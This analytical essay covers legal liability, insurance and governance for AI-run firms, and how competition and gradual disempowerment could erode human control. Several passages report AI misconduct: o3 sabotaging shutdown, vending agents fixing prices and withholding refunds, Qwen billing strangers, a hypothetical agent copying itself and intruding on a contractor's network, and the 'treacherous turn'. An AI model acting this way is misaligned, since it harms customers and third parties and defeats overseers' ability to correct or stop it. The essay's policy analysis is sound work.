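Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, offered them optional exclusions for generative AI from January 2026. Insurers can use these to remove claims arising from generative AI from general liability policies, the ordinary cover a shop buys in case it injures someone. The insurer W. R. Berkley drafted a much broader exclusion for policies that cover directors and professional mistakes. An owner's existing business policy may therefore not cover harm caused by a new AI manager.

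Other insurers sell specialized cover for AI. The reinsurer Munich Re has insured the performance of AI systems since 2018. In 2025 the start-up Armilla began offering policies through Lloyd's of London that cover losses when an AI tool performs worse than expected. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, founded around the same time, combines insurance for AI agents with a safety standard and outside tests. If such tests predict accidents, insurers could use the results to reward precautions.

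Insurers worry most that many firms could cause losses at the same time. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 firms, each with an independent 1 percent chance a year of causing a $10 million loss. It can expect about ten losses a year, or $100 million, and will rarely see more than 20. But if all the firms run on one model and the same flaw sets off every accident, the insurer may pay nothing for decades and then owe $10 billion. It would have to hold far more money in reserve, cap its total payments or refuse to cover the firms.

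Any compulsory scheme would therefore need a plan for losses that no private insurer will accept. It could also copy a rule from Britain's 2018 law on automated vehicles. When an insured self-driving car causes an accident, the insurer generally pays the victim and then tries to recover the money from whoever was responsible. With a similar rule, the owner of the burned house would not have to work out whether the operator or the developer was to blame.

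### Making the developer pay

Developer liability falls on the party that knows most about the model and often has the most money. The SAFE AI Act, a bipartisan bill still in discussion draft in the US House of Representatives, would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). Most of the bill's measures would not take effect for 18 months.

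*Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026) emphasizes civil penalties and says states could adopt stronger protections. Civil penalties normally go to the government, so the liability rule matters more to victims.

Whether the rule applies would depend largely on whose intentions count. When the model Qwen 3.8 billed 50 strangers for audits they had not ordered, nobody had told it to, so the rule might well apply. But if an owner tells an agent to "do whatever it takes" and it then cheats a supplier, the developer could argue that the agent did what the owner asked.

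Lawmakers and campaigners have suggested several other versions. Representative Lori Trahan's CLAIM Act would make it easier for outsiders to sue the companies behind AI models, according to *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026). The Future of Life Institute (2026), a group that campaigns on AI risk, has drafted a model state law that would make developers of the most advanced models strictly liable for catastrophic harm, which would probably not include a house burning down. Victims would not have to prove negligence, a defect or the absence of human control, and they would have six years from discovering the injury to sue. Developers could not use contracts to make their customers cover the cost.

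The group's alternative bill would cover such a fire more readily. It treats the developer as the model's manufacturer unless someone else has substantially and unforeseeably altered the model. The Future of Life Institute would let courts hold developers, distributors and deployers jointly liable, so a victim could collect the full amount from any of them. The liable parties would then divide the cost according to how much each contributed to the harm. This keeps some pressure on the heater firm that would disappear if only the developer had to pay.

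By contrast, the Illinois General Assembly's bill *SB3444* (2026) would protect developers from liability for critical harms that they did not cause intentionally or recklessly, provided they published a safety protocol and a transparency report. A developer that was careless but not reckless could then avoid paying for such harms if it had published both documents.

The European Commission withdrew its proposed AI Liability Directive in 2025. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) describes renewed calls for a replacement after recent incidents with AI agents. The EU's revised product liability rules, due to apply to products sold after December 9, 2026, expressly include software. They cover injury and property damage caused by defective products, but not purely financial losses like Moffatt's.

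Developer liability has limits too. A developer can train a model to ask for safety certificates, but it can't inspect every heater, and it has little control over a model that anyone can download and modify. Ramakrishnan (2026) argues that relying only on liability after the fact is inadequate and "in certain respects perverse", because society depends on developers to discover the risks of their own models. A developer that investigates a danger may create evidence for a future lawsuit against it. Ramakrishnan therefore wants government bodies or neutral experts to check developers' work in advance.

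### The A-corp proposal

All these remedies work only if the victim can find out whose agent did the damage. *How to Count AIs*, a 2026 proposal by the law professors Yonathan Arbel and Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein, describes a hypothetical case where this is impossible. In 2030 a person lets an AI assistant improve a slow internet connection. The assistant makes seventeen copies of itself and consults agents from several other companies. Three months later, the FBI arrives because the home network has been using a defense contractor's network without permission. The records name an agent that no one admits to running, and some of the other agents no longer exist.

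Arbel and colleagues distinguish two kinds of identity for AI agents. "Thin" identity links each action by an agent to a responsible human, much as banks have to know who their customers are. "Thick" identity picks out the AI actors themselves by sorting copies, sub-agents and models into lasting units with consistent goals.

They argue that with thin identity alone, the law could penalize only an AI agent's owner. That would be as strange as a court being able to penalize only Walmart when a Walmart employee attacked someone, even though Walmart may have had no way to foresee or prevent the attack. Owners of AI agents often can't foresee what the agents will do either, and checking every step would defeat the purpose of delegating.

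Penalizing an AI agent is useless if the penalty falls on the wrong one, which is why thick identity matters. Suppose nobody can tell the twins Anna and Betty apart, and Anna always gets the blame. If Betty doesn't care about Anna, punishing Anna won't deter Betty. If the twins share all their goals, Anna may even confess to Betty's crimes so that Betty can carry on. Copies of an AI agent could behave in either way, and an observer can't easily tell which.

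Their solution is the algorithmic corporation, or A-corp, a legal entity that identifiable people own and AI agents run. It could own property, make contracts, sue and be sued. It would work roughly like this:

1. A person registers an A-corp. A public registry gives it a unique number and records its owner, and any later change of owner takes effect only once the registry records it.
2. The owner gives a private key, a secret code that works as a signature, to an AI manager. The registry holds a matching public key, which anyone can use to check the signature.
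3. The manager issues digital certificates with limited powers to other agents. One agent may read the network settings but not change them, and another may spend up to $100.
4. When an agent tries to buy something, the seller checks its certificate against the registry in a fraction of a second. If the purchase exceeds the agent's limit, the check fails, as it does with a credit card.
5. If something goes wrong, investigators follow the certificates back to the A-corp and its owner.

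Anything an agent does with a valid certificate counts as the A-corp's own act, so the A-corp could not argue, as Air Canada in effect did, that the software was responsible. Web browsers already use similar certificates to check that a website is genuine. Arbel and colleagues advise against using a blockchain because they want the state to be able to see who owns what.

They don't expect businesses to adopt the system widely enough on their own. A pedestrian hit by a delivery robot has no chance to check its certificate beforehand, and a money launderer has reason to avoid checking. They want the law to eventually require agents that take significant actions to use an A-corp, and businesses to verify it. A business that failed to verify might share the liability.

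The tracing part of this proposal is convincing. It would help the heater customer find the right defendant, and it would restore some of the ownership information that the US Treasury stopped collecting from domestic companies. But a registered owner can still be a nominee, so someone would have to check identities properly.

### Would AI agents respond to penalties?

The argument for thick identity depends on what Arbel and colleagues call the resource constraint thesis. An agent needs resources, above all computing power, to pursue any goal. If an A-corp holds those resources, a fine makes the agents' goals harder to reach, so capable agents will avoid conduct that leads to fines.

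An AI manager could also lose everything by giving its key to an agent with different goals, so it would share full control only with agents it trusted. Managers that chose badly would run out of money and disappear. In time, each surviving A-corp should behave like a single actor with consistent goals, even if no outsider knows how many agents it contains.

There is some evidence that AI agents respond to penalties. In vending simulations, Claude Opus 5 ignored refund requests when it saw no clear penalty, and Opus 4.8 refused to collude, apparently to avoid punishment. Arbel and colleagues have built an online simulation that shows how language models react to changing legal penalties. But Claudius, Anthropic's AI shopkeeper, kept giving discounts despite a warning that it could go bankrupt, so an agent like it may also disregard fines.

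The penalty also matters to an agent only if the agent's goal lasts long enough to be affected by it. A lawsuit next year won't deter an agent whose only task is to finish an order tonight. And the money ultimately belongs to the owner, who could take it all as dividends and close the A-corp. Arbel and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that owners might in effect pay agents a salary by letting them spend some of the firm's money on their own goals. That would give the agents something to lose, but owners would then be funding goals they may not understand.

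The judgment-proof problem would remain even if an agent responded perfectly to penalties. With $1 million to lose, the agent would correctly calculate that the $200,000 precaution was not worth taking. The proposal keeps limited liability for owners by default but would allow unlimited liability if experience supported it. It predicts that courts will pierce the veil of underfunded A-corps and that customers will avoid them. This would help a bank that can refuse a loan more than it would help the neighbor whose house also burns down.

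Competition among A-corps is similarly limited because it removes only those that run out of money. It removes lawbreakers only if penalties are large and likely enough to bankrupt them. Where cheating is profitable and hard to detect, competition would favor A-corps that cheat.

One objection is that this idea treats software as if it had desires and fears. Arbel and colleagues reply that they need only a pattern of behavior, in which the system changes course when one route to its goal becomes more expensive. This is a good answer, since we can predict what a thermostat will do without settling whether it wants anything. But their claim then depends on the behavior being stable. They cite experiments by Palisade Research in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 initial runs. The model resisted less when the researchers asked it to let "the machine", rather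 than "yourself", be shut down. If such a small change in wording matters, an agent's response to a fine might also depend on how the fine is described.

Another objection is that an agent might obey the law while it is weak and stop once it has enough power, which AI researchers call a treacherous turn. An A-corp would help it accumulate that power. Arbel and colleagues answer that the wealth would at least be visible and open to seizure. An agent that could prosper lawfully would also have less to gain by going rogue, and other A-corps that benefit from trade would have reason to stop it.

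As in a cartel, these incentives work only while future trade is worth more than cheating once. An agent that expected to escape all future penalties, or to move the money before a court could freeze it, would have no such reason to hold back. The other A-corps might also run on the same model and defect for the same reason at the same time. A-corps could make many small offenses less attractive, but they offer little protection against an agent that is patient and strong. (On the worry that A-corps would leave people with less power over the economy, their authors rely mainly on taxes and votes.)

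### A holding company with an off switch

*Precautionary Governance of Autonomous AI* (Brensing, 2026) proposes a company structure that needs no new law. An AI system runs an operating company from day to day. A holding company owns the operating company and serves as its director. A natural person controls the holding company and can veto decisions or shut the AI down. The structure could be set up in Cyprus or Malta because both let one company serve as director of another, and Brensing is developing a pilot in Cyprus.

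The operating company would publish quarterly reports, keep secure records of its important decisions and submit to an annual outside audit. Certain events, such as a crime or a serious security breach, would suspend the AI system's authority automatically. Others, such as repeated well-founded complaints, would lead to a review.

These stopping rules are more concrete than anything in the A-corp proposal, and they give a named person the right and the means to intervene. The plan is less convincing about compensation. The holding company is supposed to bear "ultimate legal liability", but it can have as few assets as the firm it owns. Brensing replies to critics that courts can pierce the veil if someone uses the structure to avoid legal obligations. The New York taxi case suggests that victims can't count on that, so the structure would still need insurance or capital.

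Its purpose is also in some tension with human control. The operating company would spend half of its net profit on research, legal work and advocacy, including for the possible recognition of artificial entities. Brensing wants people and AI systems to cooperate, rather than people to control the systems, and lists arbitrary shutdowns among the abuses that should carry a cost. A person worried about that cost may shut a system down too late.

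### Agents that obey the law, and duties for people alone

Another approach is to prevent the harm instead of pricing it. Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues propose building AI agents that obey the law themselves and, as Brensing summarizes, have a duty to refuse unlawful instructions. The agents would have legal duties without needing rights or property.

This has an advantage over fines because it doesn't depend on how much the firm can lose. Negligence law often requires a precaution if it costs less than the harm it would prevent. In the example it does ($200,000 against $400,000), so a law-following agent should take the precaution even if its firm has only $1 million.

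Knowing the law is not enough to make an agent follow it, as Opus 5's cartels in the vending simulations suggest. A standard such as "reasonable care" is also harder to apply than a ban on cartels, and an unscrupulous owner could choose a less law-abiding model. If a law-following agent makes an honest mistake, the victim still needs someone to pay for the harm.

Many legal scholars think only people should bear duties. Arbel and colleagues quote the law professor Jack Balkin, who sees the main question as "how to allocate rights and duties among human beings" when AI systems cause harm. Joanna Bryson, Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant warned in 2017 that legal personhood for AI would let companies shift responsibility onto artificial entities. According to Brensing, this concern helped defeat a 2017 European Parliament proposal for "electronic persons".

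Liability can influence how people use an AI agent, because they decide whether to use it, for what work and with how much money at risk. An owner who must pay for every fire the firm's heaters cause, even when no one was careless, has a reason to buy insurance, choose a safer model or stay out of the heater business. The usual objection is that people cannot control every decision an agent makes. Arbel and colleagues go further and argue that holding a person liable for harm that was impractical to prevent "supplies no deterrence", but this overlooks the owner's choices about whether and how to use the agent.

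Human liability fails to compensate victims only when no owner can be found, as with an LLC that has no members, or when no owner can pay. Requiring firms to have insurance before they trade would cover both cases without anyone having to decide whether an AI agent can bear a legal duty.

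## How competition can push people out of company decisions

Liability gives owners a reason to keep a person in charge of an AI agent's riskier decisions, but competition may give them a stronger reason to remove that person. If human approval makes a firm slower or more expensive than its rivals, its owner has to drop the approval or lose business to firms that have already dropped it. This could happen even if every owner would prefer to keep people in charge. How quickly it happens depends on how much firms gain by dropping human approval, which nobody has measured. The best data from 2025 and 2026 show people giving AI agents more freedom while still supervising most of what they do.

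### From cheaper decisions to lost control

The argument starts from the claim that AI agents will make business decisions faster and more cheaply than people. BCG, a consultancy, imagines an insurer with no employees that charges half the usual premiums and settles claims in minutes. It also reported in 2025 that the cost of using AI models was falling about tenfold a year. BCG sells advice on such changes, so it has an interest in making the threat vivid.

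AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who now leads AI at Meta, argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that rivals will outpace any company that refuses to let AI guide its decisions. They expect managers to hand over authority through many small choices that each save time or money, without anyone intending to give it up.

Suppose a retailer's AI agent makes 2,000 pricing and purchasing decisions a day, and a person paid $40 an hour needs three minutes to check each one. Checking then costs $2 per decision and takes about 13 people. If one decision in 100 contains a mistake that would cost the firm $500, and the checkers catch half of these mistakes, checking saves 1% × 50% × $500 = $2.50 per decision, which is more than it costs. If a better model makes only one such mistake in 500 decisions, checking saves just $0.50 per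 decision, and the firm does better without it.

If each mistake also did $3,000 of damage to outsiders who can't make the firm pay, checking would still be worth $3.50 per decision to the firm and outsiders combined (0.2% × 50% × $3,500). Human approval can therefore stop being profitable for the firm while it is still worthwhile overall.

Next, customers and investors move to the cheaper firms. In BCG's story, an established insurer's share price collapses within hours of the new rival's launch. BCG reports that venture capitalists put about $116 billion into AI companies in the first half of 2025, more than in all of 2024. This suggests that investors expect AI to be profitable, but most of that money went to firms with human managers.

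In the last step, the remaining people can no longer follow the decisions well enough to take back control of them. Hendrycks and colleagues expect people to lose the skills they would need, and compare a dependent economy to a power grid that people depend on too much to switch off. Some people in finance already see a milder version of the problem. *An eye on AI in financial services*, a summary of a global survey by the law firm Burges Salmon, reports the view that traditional manual oversight does not suit AI systems and that errors become harder to detect as decisions become more automated.

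People lose control of the decisions they delegate when no one can tell whether a decision was good or knows how to make it differently. Companies stopped doing payroll by hand long ago, but they still control it because they can change what they pay people.

### The production web

*What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, by the AI researcher Andrew Critch (2021), contains the best-known story of where this could lead. In the story, technology companies start selling "management assistant" software that reads a firm's accounts and messages and recommends more profitable decisions. Managers find that it can also direct their staff. Companies that automate less fall behind, so nearly all companies automate.

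The most automated companies then begin to trade mainly with one another. Firms in materials, construction, property and utilities, together with robotic factories, form a "production web" that needs nothing from companies outside it. They sell people large amounts of cheap goods, which makes it hard to show a court that they are doing harm. They also stop using banks run by people, which are too slow for them, so regulators lose the payment records they relied on. The boards still exist, but their members can't tell whether the companies are "serving or merely appeasing humanity".

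Critch retells the story with engineers automated before managers, and again with banks that automate themselves and keep the companies' business. The outcome is the same because competitive pressure drives it, whichever company takes each step. He compares this to a group walking to a restaurant, which still gets there even though the person in front may change and someone who wanders off will usually rejoin. On this view, shutting down or correcting one company would achieve little, since its rivals would take over its role.

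The story ends with human extinction, after the companies use up farmland, drinking water and oxygen. This ending is much more speculative than the beginning, in which managers automate their own jobs because their competitors are doing it. The companies' shareholders are people, and an AI manager that served them faithfully would presumably warn them long before the oxygen ran out. The ending requires either AI managers whose goals have drifted from their owners', or owners who all want to slow down but can't agree to do it together.

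### How fast could AI-operated firms take over a market?

Suppose the sales of AI-operated firms grow faster than those of other firms by a constant rate *s* per year. After *t* years,

AI-operated firms' share / other firms' share = starting ratio × exp(*st*)

At 10 percent of the market the ratio is 1/9, and at 90 percent it is 9, so it has to grow 81-fold. The natural logarithm of 81 is about 4.39, so this takes 4.39/*s* years. If *s* is 0.2, the ratio rises by about 22 percent a year and the change takes about 22 years. If *s* is 0.8, the ratio more than doubles every year and the change takes about 5.5 years.

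These figures are an illustration, not a forecast, and they change a lot with the assumptions.

| Growth advantage *s* | Other assumptions | Time to reach 90% of the market |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | Start at 10% | 5.5 years |
| 0.2 | Start at 10% | 22 years |
| 0.2 | Start at 1% | 34 years |
| 0.05 | Start at 10% | 88 years |
| 0.01 | Start at 10% | 439 years |
| 0.8, halving every five years | Start at 10%; rivals gradually catch up | 10 years |
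| 0.2, halving every five years | Start at 10%; rivals gradually catch up | Never; the share levels off at about 32% |
| 0.2 | Start at 10%; 30% of customers buy only from firms run by people | Never; the share stays below 70% |

The growth advantage, *s*, matters much more than the starting share. A starting share one-tenth as large adds only 12 years at *s* = 0.2, while cutting *s* to 0.01 adds more than 400. Forms of human oversight that slow growth only slightly are therefore valuable, because a firm that loses only one percentage point of growth a year by keeping people in charge can stay in the market for centuries.

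For now *s* may well be negative, since all 15 businesses in Andon Labs' December 2026 trial lost money. The formula also describes only new firms replacing old ones, which leaves out a faster route, where existing firms hand decisions to AI agents. A supermarket chain could hand over its pricing in a weekend without gaining any customers. Most of the change in the production web happens this way.

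### Machines that copy themselves

In *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence*, Ely and Szentes (2024) model self-copying machines that crowd out goods for people until human consumption falls to zero. Exponential growth also drives this result. They assume that every machine wears out after one round and must be replaced. Its software decides how many copies it makes before it starts making consumer goods, and every copy gets the same software. People decide only how much electricity to give each machine, and the total supply is fixed.

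For example, suppose 100 machines produce 200 units a round. If each machine makes one copy of itself, the economy gets 100 replacement machines and 100 units of consumer goods, which is the best it can do in this example. Now a software error leads a few machines to make 1.01 copies each. Whether the error spreads depends on what buyers know:

1. If buyers can read the software perfectly, they can refuse to pay for faulty machines. Firms then lose money by letting those machines make extra copies, so they cut the electricity and the fault doesn't spread. The best outcome can be stable.
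2. If buyers know nothing about the software, a faulty machine sells for the same price as any other and gets the same electricity. It makes more copies, so its descendants take over.
3. If buyers see an imperfect reading of how many copies a machine's parent made, the faulty machines still take over, however accurate the reading is.

The third case is the paper's main result. Suppose a reading can be wrong by up to *a*, and *G*(*x*) is the chance that the error is no more than *x*. Normal machines make one copy, so their readings never exceed 1 + *a*. Even if buyers scrap all the offspring of any machine with a higher reading, a line of faulty machines that make *h* copies each multiplies every round by at least

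*h* × *G*(1 + *a* − *h*)

The fault spreads if the number of copies a machine makes, multiplied by its chance of not being scrapped, is above 1. Let *a* be 0.1, and suppose errors become steadily rarer as they get larger. A machine that makes 1.01 copies then has a 0.5 percent chance of giving a suspicious reading, so its line multiplies by about 1.01 × 0.995 = 1.005. A machine that makes 1.05 copies has a 12.5 percent chance, so its line multiplies by about 1.05 × 0.875 = 0.92. Buyers who scrap every machine that gives a suspicious reading can therefore eliminate the larger fault but not the smaller one.

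Once copying takes over, the number of machines in the example rises to 400. Each gets a quarter of its original electricity and can make only one unit, its own replacement. No output is left for people, even though they still own the firms and the power supply, because machines and electricity now sell for nothing. Hadfield and Koh describe this as a stark failure of the first welfare theorem, the standard result that competitive markets are efficient under ideal conditions.

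The model assumes that machines pass on their faults exactly, that nobody can rewrite their software, and that no government can step in. But the result depends mainly on an assumption about detection. Halving a small fault halves its growth advantage, but in the example it cuts the chance of detection by three-quarters, so some fault is always small enough to spread despite scrapping. If every error between −0.1 and 0.1 were equally likely, the machine that makes 1.01 copies would have a 5 percent chance of a suspicious reading. Its line would multiply by only 1.01 × 0.95 = 0.96, and strict scrapping would eliminate it. Ely and Szentes exclude this case by assuming that the probability of an error falls smoothly to zero at the limits.

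The result also doesn't establish how fast faults grow. In the first version of the example, the fastest-growing fault gains at least 0.5 percent a round, so it takes at most about 140 rounds to double. If readings were ten times more accurate, the guaranteed gain would fall to 0.005 percent and doubling could take nearly 14,000 rounds, which would give people plenty of time to notice that there were fewer consumer goods.

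The assumption about inheritance is also weak, at least for now. A company normally installs software from a master copy and can check that each installation matches it exactly, so faults do not build up from one machine to the next. The assumption would be more realistic if AI systems designed and trained their own successors, because there would then be no exact original to compare them with.

### Why people might keep their place

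Firms will keep human judgment as long as it is profitable. *The Reverse Big Push* (2026) cites a field experiment in which clients relied more on a service with a human specialist involved, and got more value from it, than on AI alone. It also cites research finding that AI investments add the most value in firms whose staff have widely spread expertise. Such a firm would lose ground to competitors if it removed its people. But this evidence comes from current or older models, and as the retailer's example shows, human checking can become less valuable as models improve. Clients who simply prefer to deal with a person may keep that preference even then.

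Customers and lenders may also insist that someone be responsible for the firm. BCG points out that people might not trust a new insurer to pay their claims if it has no employees, and suggests that established companies could guarantee its promises. It expects human founders to keep legal responsibility for AI-only firms for the foreseeable future. But a lender mainly wants someone who will repay the loan, and this person doesn't have to make the firm's decisions. A guarantor or a nominee director might be enough. The demand for a responsible person would probably limit firms with nobody behind them more than firms whose owners leave everything to an AI agent.

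A law can remove the competitive disadvantage by requiring every firm to check its decisions. If every retailer has to pay $2 to check each decision, none of them loses customers to a rival that skips the check. The US rule requiring brokers to screen orders before they reach the market works this way.

Such a law may be necessary because firms can't be expected to restrain themselves, even if they understand the consequences. *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) models competing firms that can see exactly how automation reduces workers' income and spending, but still automate more than they would if they decided together. Suppose 100 firms can each save $300,000 a year by replacing a team, but each replacement costs every firm $5,000 in profit because the former staff buy less. A firm that acts alone gains $295,000. If all 100 do it, each saves $300,000 but loses $500,000, leaving it $200,000 worse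 off.

*The Reverse Big Push* finds that the outcome can depend on what firms expect other firms to do. Human teams are a fixed cost, so firms can afford them more easily when sales are high, and sales are higher when other firms also pay human teams. An economy could then settle into a state with more human teams or one with fewer. A temporary rule might be enough to keep it in the state with more, whereas in the 100-firm example the rule would have to be permanent.

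The usual objection to a national law is that business will move abroad. In one of Critch's versions, countries with loose rules attract automated companies and grow quickly, and stricter countries relax their rules or decline. A government can partly address this by applying its rules to everyone who sells in its market, as many already do with product safety. Its exporters would still be at a disadvantage in other markets. Even so, a common rule is the most convincing reply to the competitive argument, provided officials can check that firms follow it.

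### Can owners choose obedient managers?

Owners can also replace an AI manager that ignores them. In *The Selfish Machine*, Boudry and Friederich apply this point to AI development in general. People decide which AI systems to copy, and they can choose traits such as docility and obedience, much as breeders did with domestic animals. Even fierce competition need not favor selfish systems if buyers don't want them. Boudry and Friederich accept that AI systems reproducing without human supervision would be a grave danger.

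Their argument works only if owners can see the traits they care about. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) tests what happens when a market rewards other traits. Groups of 20 agents, all running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differing only in their standing instructions, answered arithmetic questions for 25 rounds. Each agent earned 100 units for any answer, right or wrong, and paid one unit for every token it wrote. When an agent went bankrupt, the researchers replaced it with one whose instructions were a reworded copy of a top earner's.

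At first, the average agent wrote 309 tokens per question and lost 209 units a round, enough to use up its starting balance of 1,000 in the fifth round. By the end, average use had fallen to 160 tokens and accuracy from 37 to 10 percent. In a second market, where tokens were free but a wrong answer cost 500 units, accuracy rose to 94 percent. Accuracy did not fall in a third group, where the researchers replaced agents at random, so the rewording alone does not explain the drop.

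Nobody told the agents the payment rules or that they could go bankrupt, so none of them chose to cut corners. Real customers would soon stop paying for wrong sums. But buyers often can't judge quality until much later, if ever, and an owner who looks only at monthly profit has a similar problem.

In *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, Lo and Zhao (2026) work out more generally when people's choices would favor helpful AI. In their model, helping people uses up resources, so AI systems that do it grow more slowly. But systems that share the same technology can all fail at once, and people may then choose to restore the helpful ones first. Helping people therefore works like insurance against such failures, and competition can favor it.

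This stops working if people can't tell helpful systems from selfish ones accurately enough, or if AI systems can recover without human help. Lo and Zhao also point out that someone has to pay for the checking while everyone benefits, so people may leave it to others. Heavy penalties don't solve the problem if the checks are poor, because systems can then gain by seeming helpful or evading the checks. The result is purely theoretical, but it suggests that owners can select obedient AI managers now, while firms still depend on banks, servers and repairs that people control, and that they may not always be able to.

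### How much firms have delegated so far

The best measurements come from Anthropic, which recorded how people used its models and published the results in February 2026. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), as reproduced by The Greek Courier, concludes that people give the models less freedom than the models can handle. If competition were already forcing firms to delegate as much as possible, this gap should be small.

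However, the gap may be closing. According to a summary by the software company Cosmic, new users of the coding agent Claude Code let it act without step-by-step approval in roughly 20 percent of sessions, while users with about 750 sessions of experience did so in over 40 percent. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, so they were still supervising it, but by watching and stepping in rather than approving each step. Part of the increase may also reflect the time people take to change Claude Code's default setting, which asks for approval.

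jc-aiwiki's *Measuring agent autonomy*, another summary, gives figures from Anthropic's own use of Claude Code. Between August and December 2025, the success rate on the hardest tasks doubled while human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. This is the pattern in the retailer's example, where better models make checking less worthwhile.

When outside customers built agents on Anthropic's models, a person was involved in some way in 73 percent of the actions the agents took with software tools, and only 0.8 percent of the actions were irreversible. Software engineering made up about half of this activity, and programmers can usually undo a bad change. An agent that pays a firm's suppliers, emails its customers and dismisses its staff would take irreversible actions much more often. The figures therefore show how far people trust agents with code, but are weak evidence about who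 sets prices or chooses strategy.

Surveys cover more kinds of business, but they record what firms say about themselves. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), a survey of British financial firms conducted with the Financial Conduct Authority, found that 75 percent were already using AI. The Stack's *UK banks deploy fully autonomous AI models despite systemic risk* reports that 55 percent of the uses involved some automated decision-making. In about a quarter of those, the AI made a range of decisions but left critical or ambiguous ones to people. Only 2 percent of all uses were fully autonomous, and most of the models were used for low-impact tasks.

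Industry surveys suggest much more delegation. CIO Dive cites a June 2026 report by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, in which 62 percent of financial firms had deployed AI agents and 93 percent of those, or about 58 percent of all the firms, gave the agents some autonomy. This is consistent with the British result, because a bank with one autonomous agent and 49 supervised ones would count fully in the Alliance's survey but as one use in 50 in the British one. "Autonomy" could also mean anything from sorting emails to approving loans.

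BCG, which has more incentive than most to find examples, wrote in 2025 that no true AI-only firm yet existed. The British regulators are now working on a new survey, according to the UK government's *Financial Services AI Adoption Plan*. If the survey repeats the question about fully autonomous uses, it will be one of the first official measures of whether financial firms are handing more decisions to AI.

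## How people could lose control of the economy as a whole

If AI agents took over decisions at most large firms, people might lose control of the economy even if no firm broke the law and no AI system tried to seize power. The best-known version of this argument is gradual disempowerment, the hypothesis that people lose influence over the economy, state and culture step by step as AI replaces their participation. The argument is fairly convincing about how most people could lose influence, but less convincing that everyone would, because a few owners and officials might keep their power or gain more.

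### Why the economy serves people now

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, build the argument from six claims:

1. Economies, governments and cultures broadly give people what they want, but nothing guarantees that they always will.
2. People influence them deliberately, for example by voting or choosing what to buy. People also influence them simply because firms and governments can't run without human work and thought.
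3. If AI does that work, people's deliberate and automatic influence both weaken.
4. Some existing incentives reward harm, and AI systems may pursue those rewards more effectively than people do.
5. The economy, the state and culture affect one another, so trouble in one can spread to the others.
6. If all of them drift away from what people want, people could become unable to command resources or influence events, and eventually even to feed themselves.

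People also have a less familiar, automatic influence on the economy through working and spending. A shopper can buy coffee because farmers, drivers and baristas all earn money by supplying it, and she has money because someone pays her to work. Kulveit and colleagues point out that consumer spending makes up about 70 percent of the US economy and that about 60 percent of national income has gone to labor for over a century. Firms that ignore people therefore struggle to find both customers and staff. The claim that this influence depends on firms needing people is hard to test, because no large economy has yet been able to do without human workers.

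AI-operated firms would directly weaken people's influence over the economy, because they have no human managers and may have few workers. In the vending simulations, agents fixed prices and withheld refunds, which are small examples of AI pursuing rewards through harmful conduct. These firms have less bearing on culture or the state, although a rich company can lobby and may have a constitutional right to spend money on elections.

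People could lose control of the economy through decisions made for ordinary reasons, even if nobody intends that result and no AI system seeks power. For example, an owner might stop paying people to check an agent's decisions because the checks cost more than they save. A finance ministry might try to attract the AI-operated firms that pay the most tax, and a company might lobby against a rule that would slow its software down.

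*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) defines control at this scale as humanity's collective ability to set and reset the goals that shape its future. By this definition, delegating decisions is a loss of control only if people can't take enough of them back.

### Growing richer while losing influence

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. In the relative version, people may live better than ever while their share of economic power shrinks. Suppose people's spending starts at 70 percent of the economy and grows by 3 percent a year, while the economy grows by 10 percent. After 30 years, people would spend about 2.4 times as much as before, but their share would have fallen to about 10 percent. Most of the economy would then produce things for AI-operated firms to use, such as computing centers.

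In the absolute version, people struggle to meet basic needs in an economy that looks rich. AI-operated firms might outbid them for land and energy. A farmer who earns $2,000 a year from a field would probably lease it to a computing center for $20,000. A million such leases might raise the price of food.

The relative version needs fewer assumptions than the absolute one. In the absolute version, the farmer still collects the $20,000, so people go hungry only if they own too little to benefit from higher rents and nobody with money or political power helps them. The danger therefore depends heavily on who owns the land and the firms, and on whether governments still answer to people who own neither.

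### How one safeguard can weaken another

Governments also depend on people to pay taxes, apply the law and follow orders as soldiers. Soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd, which limits what even a dictator can do. Kulveit and colleagues argue that this dependence helped to produce public education and wider voting rights. If AI-operated firms paid most of the taxes and AI systems did much of the policing, a government would have less to lose by ignoring its citizens.

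Governments could tax AI-operated firms and give people the money to make up for lost wages. Kulveit and colleagues accept that this could replace the income but warn that it would make the state responsible for supporting people. Citizens who used to fund the government would now depend on it, and they would have less to bargain with if it cut their payments.

Culture could come under similar pressure. Beliefs that ruined a community have tended to disappear with it. AI systems could keep producing and spreading such beliefs without needing healthy human followers. Companies could also pay to promote the idea that resisting automation is foolish, much as tobacco companies spent decades influencing public attitudes and policy.

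But these connections can also protect people. Voters can regulate companies, and journalists can expose officials. Tom Davidson's *thoughts on gradual disempowerment* asks why the three systems, which start out in good order, would not keep one another that way. Kulveit and colleagues answer that the connections carry good and bad influence equally well, while competition pushes firms, governments and cultures towards using more AI. The argument therefore depends on how strong that competition is.

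### Four ways to own the firms

Who owns AI-operated firms affects how people's income can diverge from their control of the economy. Imagine a country of 100 households whose firms pay $6 million a year in wages and make $4 million in profit. After AI agents take over running the firms, output doubles to $20 million, wages fall to $1 million, or $10,000 per household, and profits rise to $19 million.

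| Owner of the firms | Yearly income per household | Who can change a firm's course |
|---|---|---|
| All households, in equal shares | $200,000 | Shareholders, if enough of them vote together |
| Five rich households | $3.81 million for the five, $10,000 for the other 95 | The five owners |
| A public fund that pays out all profits | $200,000 | The government, and voters through it |
| No human owner | $10,000 | Legislators, regulators and courts |

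The economy has doubled in all four cases, so its size reveals nothing about who benefits or who is in charge.

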